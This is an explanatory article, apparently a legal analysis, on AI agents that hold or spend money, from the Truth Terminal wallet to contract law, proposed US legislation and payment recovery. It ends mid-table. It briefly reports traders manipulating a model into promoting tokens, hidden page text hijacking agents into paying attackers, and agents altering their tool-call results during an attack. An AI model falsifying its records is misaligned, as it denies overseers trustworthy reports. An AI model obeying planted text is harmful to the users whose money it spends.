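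Ayrey could have spent everything in the wallet. Until the foundation took over, the donors relied on his public promise to leave it alone, and he is not known to have set up a spending cap or second signature to enforce that promise. He also had a personal interest in the posts he approved about GOAT, because he held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, worth $875,000 at the 24 October price. He said that he had given some of it to friends and AI researchers and had made no trades since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the project worked. In January 2025 he promised to donate his GOAT to Truth Terminal once that was practical.

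Ayrey's control was also a burden. Pandey (2025), in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto*, reports that a review found him legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the management of the bot. Vasileva writes that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey a huge tax bill based on their paper value. If a tax office charged 30% on $43 million, for example, he would owe $12.9 million, and selling tokens to raise it might crash the price of most of them.

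### The foundation

Ayrey announced his solution on 23 January 2025. A foundation would hold the wallets and intellectual property connected with Truth Terminal, and a council would act for the model. The foundation can hire staff, award grants and buy processors. According to Pirate Wires, it also lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. MDZ identifies the foundation as Truth Collective, a non-profit.

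CoinGape reports that Ayrey described the arrangement as a temporary guardianship or conservatorship, in which one party manages the affairs of another who cannot manage them alone. His long-term aim is a "sovereign, independent entity". In the meantime, the foundation separates the tokens from his personal property, which should protect them better if he dies or goes bankrupt. How well it protects them from misuse depends on who can appoint and dismiss council members. Ayrey was still working on the council's structure when he announced the foundation.

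MDZ has the most recent report on the model's situation. The model's account has about 250,000 followers, roughly as many as Pirate Wires reported in March 2025. People still create memecoins and send the model tokens in the hope of a mention. The foundation manages the assets, and the model cannot spend them.

The model cannot spend the tokens because the people who hold the key have not given it access. MDZ blames the law, which does not recognize an AI as an owner. But a blockchain accepts any valid signature, so Ayrey or the foundation could give the model a key today, however a court might later rule on ownership.

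### An AI with a fortune, or an artist with a character

Protos argues sceptically that Andreessen funded a person, since Ayrey modifies the model's code and could shut it down at any moment, and that both men played along with a good story. On this reading, Truth Terminal is an art project with an AI as its public face, and its fortune is no stranger than money fans might send to a puppet. The evidence on custody supports this reading almost completely. People created the Solana wallet, held its key, chose the buyer for the FARTCOIN and set up the foundation.

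The argument that the AI itself acquired wealth depends on how the money arrived. Traders addressed their messages to the model and sent tokens to influence what it would write. Many GOAT buyers also apparently paid more because they believed that no human was writing the posts. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* (Hoang, 2024) reports that the coin lost half its value in a day when a typing error led people to suspect that a human ran the account. The price partly recovered after Ayrey explained the error.

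That drop is evidence of what buyers believed, but they could have been wrong about how much Ayrey contributed. A record of the drafts he rejected would help to show how much he did. If nearly all of them promoted GOAT, the model produced the endorsements with little help from him, but if he had to search for drafts that did, he deserves much more of the credit. Ayrey told Agnew he was unsure whether the agent was the model, the bot or the ideas that had persuaded people to act.

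I think the model attracted the money, with a good deal of human editing, but it never controlled the donated tokens. Armstrong's offer could have given it control. The traders who had coaxed and threatened the model into promoting their tokens would then have had a reason to try the same methods to make it send them money.

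## Who legally owns an agent's assets and answers for its spending

If Ayrey had given Truth Terminal the key to its wallet, the model could have spent the donated tokens, but it would not have owned them. Legal ownership, or title, is a set of rights that a court will enforce against other people: to use a thing, keep others from using it, sell it, and get it back from someone who took it. Holding a private key gives custody but none of these rights, so a thief who copies the key has custody without title.

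If an agent sells its principal's digital tokens to an innocent buyer, the principal may lose title to them as well as control. Most US states have adopted Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a 2022 addition to their shared commercial law that covers many digital tokens. Under Article 12, someone who pays for such a token in good faith, gains control of it and has no notice of anyone else's claim takes it free of that claim.

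### Why a program cannot own anything

Only a legal person can own property. Humans have that status from birth, and companies get it by statute. The status doesn't depend on intelligence, since a newborn can own a house and so can a shell company with no staff. No US statute gives it to a computer program. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

An "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises US case law on people who act for others. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and its commentary on section 1.04 explains that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, but is an "instrumentality" of the person who uses it. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, its user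 is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool.

So somebody else must own whatever is in the agent's wallet. Who that is depends mainly on how the asset got there.

| How the asset reached the wallet | Likely owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The principal put it there | The principal | Loading money into a tool does not give it away |
| The agent earned it | The person who uses the agent, subject to any contract with the provider | The sale was that person's contract |
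| A stranger gave it | Usually the person behind the agent | A gift needs a recipient who can own it |
| The agent stole it | The victim | A thief gets no title, though an innocent later buyer may |

Ownership is least certain when the assets were gifts. If a donor meant to enrich the model and not its creator, the donor has arguably given the tokens to nobody, and a court could decide that the gift failed and the donor still owns them. In Truth Terminal's case, a gift to Ayrey is the more natural reading, because his role was public and many senders mainly wanted publicity.

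Ownership of an agent's earnings can be unclear because two parties may count as the agent's user. If a consultancy rents an agent from a provider and the agent sells forecasts, both have a plausible claim to the income. Their contract should settle who owns it, and a wallet address is poor evidence of what they agreed.

### Contracts that no person has read

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program used to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about the deal or its terms. The consultancy can therefore have a valid contract for each of its 2,000 look-ups.

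Under a separate rule in Section 9 of UETA, an electronic record binds a person only if it was that person's act. According to the official commentary, this includes acts of the person's electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise accepts contracts made through electronic agents if the law attributes the agent's action to the person bound. Neither statute has a special rule for a program that does the opposite of what its user asked. UETA's drafters foresaw programs that might act autonomously, but left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

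Section 10 of UETA has a rule on errors. Suppose Ana, shopping for herself, types 11 pairs of shoes instead of one, and the shop's automated checkout gives her no chance to correct the mistake. She can cancel if she promptly reports it, follows reasonable instructions for returning the shoes and has not benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right by contract.

If Ana's agent orders the 11 pairs, this rule doesn't help her, because it covers errors by an individual dealing with someone else's program. The ordinary law of mistake applies instead. In most states, Ana would have to show that the mistake was basic to the deal, that it mattered substantially and that she did not bear the risk of it. She would also have to show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable or that the shop caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The shop might not have had reason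 to know, because it could easily think that someone was buying for a running club.

Singapore's highest court has considered a much more expensive error. In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut off its pricing program from outside market data. A trading firm, B2C2, had given its own program a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the exchange showed too few orders. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

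In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of the Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, and found that he had not set the fallback price to exploit another trader's mistake. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

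The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model, because its developers form no view about any particular purchase. The trial judge had expressly left open how the law should treat programs that might be said to have minds of their own. US law is somewhat more favorable to the mistaken party, since it can be enough that the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

### Trusts, foundations and companies without members

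Some people want an agent to have assets that no individual can treat as their own. Existing law allows this in several ways, but in all of them the legal owner is someone or something other than the program.

In a trust, a trustee holds title to property and must use it for a beneficiary or a purpose. A program cannot be the trustee, and it cannot be a beneficiary in the ordinary sense because it cannot hold rights. But the Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted, allows some trusts that have only a purpose. A founder could try to set one up "to keep this agent running", and the trustee would pay for the processors the agent runs on.

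Such trusts generally last for at most 21 years under the code, though some states allow longer. A court can remove money that exceeds what the purpose requires. The purpose may also be too vague to enforce. For example, if the trustee replaces the model with a newer one, it may be unclear whether it is still the same agent. The founder can name someone to take the trustee to court, but the agent itself cannot sue.

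A foundation avoids the need for a beneficiary. It is a legal person without shareholders, and its board can buy processors, sign contracts and hold tokens in its name. Truth Terminal has a foundation of this kind. The usual objection is that the AI then does not, for the most part, literally own the assets, because the board members are people who owe their duties to the foundation and its stated purposes. They can consult the model and ignore its answer. They could also present their own choices as the model's, and an outsider would need records of the model's outputs to tell the difference.

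Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed something more radical in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
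2. The operating agreement commits the company to act as a specified program determines.
3. The person transfers assets to the company.
4. The person resigns, and the operating agreement keeps the company in existence without members.

The program still owns nothing, but it directs a company that owns the assets. The bans in Idaho and Utah might not prevent this, because the company would be the legal person.

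The fourth step is the most doubtful. Under the uniform LLC act Bayern relies on, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The act lists rules that an operating agreement may not change, and Bayern argues that the founder can override the 90-day rule because it is not on the list. If a court disagreed, two LLCs could still avoid dissolution by each becoming the other's only member.

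Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), replied that this misreads the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thought the method could work and was alarmed by it, because such a company could commit crimes with nobody to imprison, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to forbid the method. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

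There are also practical obstacles. The US tax authority requires a human "responsible party" when a company applies for a tax number, and a bank will want to identify the people in control before it opens an account. A company that holds only tokens could avoid the bank, but anyone it harmed might recover little because its liability is limited. If it had $3,000, it could pay only $3,000 of a $1 million claim. To recover the rest, the victim would have to show that the founder was personally at fault or persuade a court to disregard the company.

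### Three disputed purchases

Suppose first that the consultancy's agent buys the $40 dataset and then three near-copies of it for $150. The total of $190 is within the $200 monthly cap. The consultancy will probably have to pay, because the sellers delivered what the agent ordered and the cap it set is evidence that it accepted this much spending.

A customer who loses money through an agent's spending may have a claim against the agent's provider, though probably not a large one. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under that cap, a customer who pays $30 a month could recover at most $360, and would first have to prove that the provider had broken a promise. An agent's poor judgement within a spending limit the customer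 set may not count as a broken promise.

In the second case, which Luitel describes, an agent buys a shirt after its user has told it not to. A human assistant who did this would have no actual authority, because that depends on what the assistant reasonably believes the principal wants. The user might still owe the shop the money because of apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the assistant may act. Leaving an assistant logged in to a shop account with a saved card could be enough.

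Neither doctrine strictly applies to a program, but a court that treats the program as the user's tool may well reach the same result. The user has a better argument if the shop planted text on its page to trick the agent into buying, because the shop then caused the mistake. There is also one fewer party to sue, because a program has nothing of its own to pay with, while a human assistant who exceeds his authority can be personally liable for the loss.

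Companies cannot easily shift the blame to their software. Air Canada argued that its chatbot had acted independently, but a tribunal rejected the defence (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*). The British Columbia tribunal ruled in 2024, not in 2022 as Cross writes, which is when the customer used the chatbot.

In the third case, nobody can identify the operator. An agent hires a freelance translator for $5,000, pays $500 in stablecoins and stops replying. The translator has a claim against whoever uses the agent but doesn't know whom to sue. The exchange that sold the stablecoins or the company that hosts the agent may know who its customer is, and a court can order it to disclose the name.

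In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, a group that governed a trading service through token votes and had no registered company or public list of members. The court let the regulator deliver the papers through a help chat box and an online forum, treated the group as an association that could be sued, and in 2023 ordered it to pay a penalty of $643,542. This approach works only if there are people behind the software, and winning a judgment does not provide the private key needed to move crypto assets.

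Tokens can have a legal owner even if no one knows who it is. If the operator has died, the tokens belong to the heirs, who may never learn of them. If the operator deliberately abandoned the tokens, the first person to take control of them may become their legal owner. The agent does not become the owner in either case.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It would give consumers the right to have an agent of their choice deal with large online platforms for them. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), calls such an agent a "custodial user agent", defined as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Luitel's summary of the introduced bill gives essentially the same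 definition. "Custodial" does not refer to custody of assets, and the agent need not hold any money.

Under the draft, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would make rules that give users an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and promptly notify the platform. After a customer revokes consent, the platform "may" deny the agent access. A firmer rule would require the platform to do so, although the draft also calls for technical standards that apply revocations in real time. Even then, revocation would block the agent's access to the platform but would not remove tokens from a wallet whose key the agent holds.

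The draft also imposes duties that no contract can waive. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions. It must take the care that a prudent person would, keep records in real time, and get specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. Providers, defined to include people who run an agent only for themselves, would have to register with the FTC.

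Buying the unwanted shirt would breach these duties, but the buyer might still have to pay for it. The draft holds a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, which a single purchase is unlikely to establish. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the introduced bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

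The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the official record of the bill, lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day he introduced it. No later action is apparent. Warner told Reuters in a September interview, carried in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, that a set of safety protocols was the only thing Congress could get done in the short term. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

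Cross reports that on 1 October 2026 Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend computer-crime liability to operators and developers whose agents cause hacking damage to outsiders.

### Banks that refuse outside agents

Warner's draft covers services with more than 50 million US customers and explicitly includes personal finance, so it could require some of the largest banks to allow agents that they now block.

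JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said in October 2026 that they do not let outside agents use customers' passwords to log in and move money. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), the immediate trigger was apparently Meta's launch of Muse, a personal assistant, a few weeks earlier. Customers can still use approved services that can read a balance but not make a payment. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Morgan Stanley and Bank of America are also restricting access.

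Wells Fargo chose to move the risk to the customer. Its terms effective 24 November 2026 treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, according to National Law Review. The bank's own notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, is milder, stating only that the bank may treat requests made through such a tool as the customer's own and may block some tools. Under a similar rule in Chase's agreement, effective 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Federal rules on disputed transfers may limit these terms, because consumers cannot waive those protections.

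Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, explained his firm's refusal by saying that neither Schwab nor its client can control an outside agent, and asked who would be liable for a mistake. The new terms answer that question. A banking source quoted in Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cautioned that a login may still be authorised if the customer shared the password. But the new terms treat permission to log in as permission for a particular transfer, which the customer has not necessarily given.

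The security argument for blocking is sound. An agent with the customer's password can do everything the customer can, has no limit of its own and leaves no separate record of what it did. But the known problem is small so far. Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week, though it may miss others, and Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A connection with its own spending limit and list of payees would deal with much of the security problem, but it would also let customers'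 agents move those deposits.

American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes accounts at the brokerage Robinhood that keep an agent's funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, though the customer still bears the risk.

### Insuring an agent's promises

Hua and colleagues propose that the provider register a promise, such as "no payments to merchants outside this list", and deposit a reserve in a smart contract in advance. Software around the agent logs its actions and regularly records a hash of the log on a blockchain, so that later changes can be detected. This matters because the provider usually holds the evidence and an agent may tamper with it. The researchers cite an investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about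 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

A user who thinks the agent has broken a promise files a claim and posts a bond. An independent verifier checks the log against the hashes and applies a fixed test to it. If the test finds a violation, or the provider doesn't produce a matching log within three days, the contract pays the user a set amount and returns the bond. Otherwise the provider receives the bond.

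In three sets of benchmark tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. The system can test only precise rules. It could compensate the shirt buyer if the provider had promised not to buy anything without a recorded approval, but it would pay the consultancy nothing for three redundant datasets bought within the cap.

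The payout may not match the loss, and the reserve can run out. In the researchers' example, a provider deposits 1 ether and promises 0.1 ether per violation, which covers ten claims. If a faulty update made the agent commit the same violation for 1,000 users overnight, 990 would have to wait for the provider to add money. A conventional insurer could pool premiums from many providers, but their agents may rely on the same few models and fail at the same time.

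The scheme also assumes that the provider installs the logging software correctly and that the agent cannot bypass it. Someone has to deposit the reserve, and the anonymous operator who hired the translator has no reason to do so.

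## Stopping further payments and recovering money already sent

A principal whose agent is misspending will usually try to stop the agent and recover the money before seeking an insurance payout, which comes from someone else's reserve.

That takes up to three powers: revocation of the agent's power to pay, withdrawal of the unspent balance, and recovery of money already paid out. A principal can have any one of them without the others:

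- **Revocation only.** The consultancy can cut off its agent's access to prepaid cloud credits, but under typical terms it cannot turn them back into cash.
- **Withdrawal only.** The consultancy and its agent both have a copy of a wallet's key. The consultancy moves the balance to a new address, but the agent can still sign, so it can spend whatever a customer sends to the old address tomorrow.
- **Recovery only.** A bank refunds a $30 debit for a subscription that the agent took out. The seller still has the account details and debits another $30 next month.

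A principal should revoke the agent's spending authority before asking for refunds, because a refund normally goes back to the account or address that paid. If a seller returns $200 to a wallet that the agent still controls, the agent can spend it again.

Revocation takes effect only when it reaches whoever checks the payment. For a card, that is the issuing bank, which can decline the next request within seconds. On a blockchain, the network has to record the cancellation. You et al. cancelled 300 authorisations for each of 12 ways of authorising a crypto payment, and all 3,600 later attempts to collect failed. But if the network records the payment first, the cancellation has no effect, so a principal who cancels while someone is submitting the payment may be too late.

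### The rails compared

The table covers recovery, which differs most from rail to rail. The bank and card rules are those of the United States.

| Rail | Who can act | Deadline | Grounds | What defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | The provider | Whatever its terms or local law set | A billing error or a legal right to a refund | Non-refundable terms, or computing already used |
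| Credit card | The card issuer, through the network | For consumers, 60 days from the statement by law; often about 120 days under network rules | Unauthorised use, or goods not delivered as agreed | The agent had apparent authority and the seller delivered |
| Consumer debit card or bank debit | The consumer's bank | 60 days from the statement | An unauthorised or incorrect transfer | The consumer gave the agent access and had not told the bank to stop |
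| Business bank debit | The business's bank | Usually two banking days | The business did not authorise the debit | Late notice or a valid authorisation |
| Wire | The banks that handle the order | Before the bank accepts the order; afterwards only with its agreement | An unauthorised, duplicate, misdirected or excessive payment | The bank followed the agreed security procedure |
| Instant payment | The recipient, if asked | None, because the payment is final within seconds | Mistake or fraud | The recipient refuses or has spent the money |
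| Issuer-controlled stablecoin | The issuer | Before the holder exchanges the tokens for something else | A court or agency order, or the issuer's own policy | No order, or one that comes too late |
| Bitcoin or ether | The recipient | None for a voluntary refund | Whatever the recipient accepts | The recipient refuses or nobody can find them |

A cloud provider controls both the account that holds the credits and the machines they are spent on. A principal who bought the credits with a card can try to dispute the purchase with the card issuer, but the provider can answer that it delivered what it sold.

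### Cards

Cancelling a card number blocks new requests, but payments the issuer has already authorised will normally still go through. The agent holds no balance, so there is nothing to withdraw.

For payments already made with a US credit card, Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, explains that a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That arguably covers an agent that went beyond its instructions.

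Regulation Z also lets a consumer dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects that some people who simply dislike their agent's choice will claim that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the card issuer investigates and credits the customer, the merchant bears the loss in practice. A merchant with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose its payment processing.

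Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition its user set but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. The airline delivered the ticket it had advertised, so the better claim may be against the company that provides the agent.

The major US card networks protect cardholders more than the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group of retail banks, all of them have voluntarily given cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, along with extra chargeback rights. Merchants pay for these protections through card fees. Zero liability covers only unauthorised payments, so it helps more when a thief uses the card than when an agent makes a bad purchase.

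A business has fewer rights than a consumer. The $50 liability limit also applies to business credit cards, though a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to more liability. The legal right to dispute charges for undelivered goods covers only consumer credit, so the consultancy would have to rely on the card network's rules.

### Bank debits and Regulation E

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, and gives strong protection against theft. Under *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50. A later report can raise that to $500. A consumer who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it can owe the full amount of any later transfers that an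 earlier report would have prevented.

These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit.

The definition excludes any transfer by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device" (a card, code or other means of access to the account). The exclusion ends once the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official comment, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given.

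Suppose a man gives his niece his debit card and PIN to buy $60 of groceries, and she withdraws $800. He bears the whole loss. If a thief had taken the card and withdrawn the $800, the man would lose no more than $50, provided he reported the theft in time. If he tells the bank at noon that his niece may no longer use the card, and she withdraws another $200 at one o'clock, the bank bears that loss.

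Regulation E defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A transfer initiated by an agent therefore falls outside the main definition of an unauthorised transfer, which requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. So it would not help a consumer to argue that the exclusion, which also refers to a "person", cannot apply to an agent.

More plausibly, a court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received access, since a corporation counts as a person, or it could treat the agent as the consumer's own tool, so that the consumer made the payment. The second reading fits better when the agent runs on the consumer's own computer and no company receives the login.

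Suppose Ana has given an agent her debit card number, and it makes a $300 purchase that she did not want and gets nothing from on each of three days:

| Day | What happens | If the company made the payment | If Ana made it through a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent spends $300, and Ana then tells the company to stop it | Ana bears the loss | Ana bears the loss |
| Wednesday | The agent spends $300, and Ana then phones her bank | Ana bears the loss | Ana bears the loss |
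| Friday | The agent spends $300 more | The bank bears the loss | Ana may bear the loss |

Telling the company on Monday does not protect her on Wednesday, because only notice to the bank counts. Under Regulation E, consumers can report unauthorised transfers by phone, in person or by letter, and notice counts once the consumer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no employee reads it. Under the tool reading, the exclusion never applied, so ending it on Wednesday may not help her on Friday. She would be safer if she also asked the bank to cancel the card number.

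Goodwin considers it largely settled that a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible until the bank has notice or breaches its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question as open, and Chargeflow (2026), a vendor of chargeback software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Goodwin's position is stronger for ordinary overspending, because the consumer loses on both plausible readings.

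The law is less clear when an attacker has taken over the agent. Under the official comments, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. If hidden text on a web page makes Ana's agent reveal her card number and the attacker uses it, she has a good claim. If the text instead makes the agent pay the attacker, the attacker never had the card number, and the bank can argue that the payment came from someone or something to which Ana had given access. The bank must prove that a transfer was authorised, but showing that Ana connected the agent may be enough.

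The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) notes that the errors Regulation E covers include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones, and warns that banks may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes. A customer would clearly have grounds to call a transfer incorrect if the bank debited $1,120 for a $112 order. The claim would be much weaker if the agent ordered the wrong shoes and the bank paid exactly what the agent had requested.

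A consumer can also stop a recurring debit by telling the bank at least three business days in advance. But this right covers only transfers that the consumer authorised to recur at "substantially regular intervals", such as a monthly subscription. Payments made by an agent that shops whenever it finds a good price do not fit that description.

None of this protects the consultancy, because Regulation E covers only accounts that natural persons hold for personal, family or household use. A business that finds a debit it did not authorise must rely on the bank network's rules, which usually give its bank only two banking days to return the debit. A small company that checks its account once a week could easily miss that deadline.

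### Wires and instant payments

State law governs wire transfers through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. Article 4A makes an exception for orders from outsiders who gained access without the customer's help, but the exception would rarely apply if the customer had given an agent the password and codes.

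A customer can cancel a wire if the bank receives notice in time to act before accepting the order. After that, the bank must agree to the cancellation. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the order must also have been unauthorised, or the sender must have mistakenly sent a duplicate, paid the wrong recipient or sent too much money. An agent that wires $5,000 to the right supplier for the wrong machine has not made any of these mistakes.

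Instant payment systems such as the Federal Reserve's FedNow make a payment final within seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient can refuse. If Regulation E requires a consumer's bank to refund an unauthorised transfer, the bank must do so even if the recipient keeps the money.

### Stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer can freeze it, but the principal can only ask the issuer, a court or an agency for a freeze.

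In the United States, the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to freeze and burn (destroy) tokens to comply with lawful orders, as the Senate Banking Committee explained before the vote. According to Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance*, this covers tokens whose holders have no relationship with the issuer, whether a company or the user holds the key. An agent that holds its own key can therefore avoid a wallet provider's limits, but the issuer can still freeze its tokens.

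The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) defines a lawful order narrowly. It must be a final and valid order issued under federal law by a court with jurisdiction or an authorised federal agency. It must also require the issuer to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer" of its stablecoins, specify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal. A phone call from the consultancy does not qualify, and an order from a state court in an ordinary contract dispute may not either, though an issuer could have other legal reasons to obey it.

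Suppose the consultancy's agent sends 5,000 USDC to a fraudster. To have the money frozen, the consultancy has to trace the address, persuade an agency or court to act, and get the order to the issuer. The fraudster can swap the USDC for ether within minutes, and ether has no issuer that could freeze it. A freeze works best when the recipient is slow or careless, or when investigators were already watching the address.

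In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a paper on the dangers of such access, Marino and Juels (2025) accept that issuers can freeze or confiscate stablecoins, but point out that the tokens remain popular for money laundering. Users can choose issuers with weak controls or mix their payments with other people's to hide the trail.

The GENIUS Act should narrow the choice of issuers by forbidding exchanges and similar businesses to offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. But the Act's limits on issuing and selling stablecoins do not apply to direct transfers between two individuals acting for themselves, or to transactions through a wallet that an individual uses to keep custody of their own assets.

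Much of the detail is still to come. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main GENIUS Act rule on 21 October 2026. Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) reports that the rule and the Act take effect on 18 January 2027, and that exchanges and similar businesses must stop dealing in non-compliant stablecoins from 18 July 2028. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* reports that the OCC left sanctions and money-laundering controls to a separate rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) describes Treasury's standards on those subjects as proposals.

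Some commenters asked the OCC to apply the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, to stablecoin issuers. The OCC replied that deciding which laws apply was outside its rule's scope, as Legal 500's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026) reports. A consumer whose agent loses stablecoins therefore cannot count on the $50 limit. The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that an agent that chooses the payment rail itself may pick a new one with fewer protections to get a lower price, and its user may not notice until something goes wrong.

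### Freezing is not giving back

A freeze stops tokens from leaving an address but does not move them to anyone else. If the issuer freezes the agent's own wallet while it still holds $8,500, the agent can no longer spend the money, but the principal cannot withdraw it either.

To compensate the owner, the issuer has to destroy the frozen tokens and create the same number at an address the owner controls. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can use a function in its Ethereum contract to destroy tokens at a blocked address, and can then issue replacements. This need not reduce an issuer's reserves. If $5,000 of reserves backs 5,000 tokens, destroying them and issuing 5,000 new ones leaves the reserves and the number of tokens unchanged.

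The GENIUS Act's definition of a lawful order covers four actions, which do not include issuing replacement tokens to a victim. A court could perhaps get a similar result by ordering a seizure and deciding who should receive the proceeds, but it would need evidence of ownership. Ownership can be hard to prove if the fraudster has mixed the consultancy's 5,000 tokens with 20,000 from other victims at one address and has already spent 10,000. The remaining 15,000 tokens cannot repay everyone in full, and a ledger of balances does not show whose tokens the fraudster spent.

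The OCC's rule also generally requires issuers to redeem stablecoins for dollars within two business days. This helps a principal turn an unspent balance into money in a bank, but only if the principal can sign transactions from the wallet.

### Bitcoin and ether

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. Before the network includes a payment in a block, someone with the private key can sometimes replace it with a competing payment that offers a higher fee. Once the payment is in a block, the principal depends on the recipient to return the money.

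Marino and Juels identify points where someone can still control the money. An exchange can block an account when someone tries to turn stolen bitcoin into dollars, and a company that holds a customer's key can refuse to sign a transaction. A court can also order a recipient to repay. Each of these works only if the principal can find the company or person who has the money, and that company or person is willing to help or within reach of a court.

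### How much a principal can lose

Let S be the money the agent spends before revocation, r the share of it that the principal recovers, and U the unspent balance that the principal cannot withdraw. The loss is

L = (1 − r)·S + U.

Suppose a principal gives an agent access to $10,000 with a cap of $500 a day and discovers the problem after three days. The agent spends the full $500 each day on things of no use, and the principal revokes its authority immediately where possible. The values of r below are assumptions, not measured recovery rates.

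| Arrangement | S | r (assumed) | U | L |
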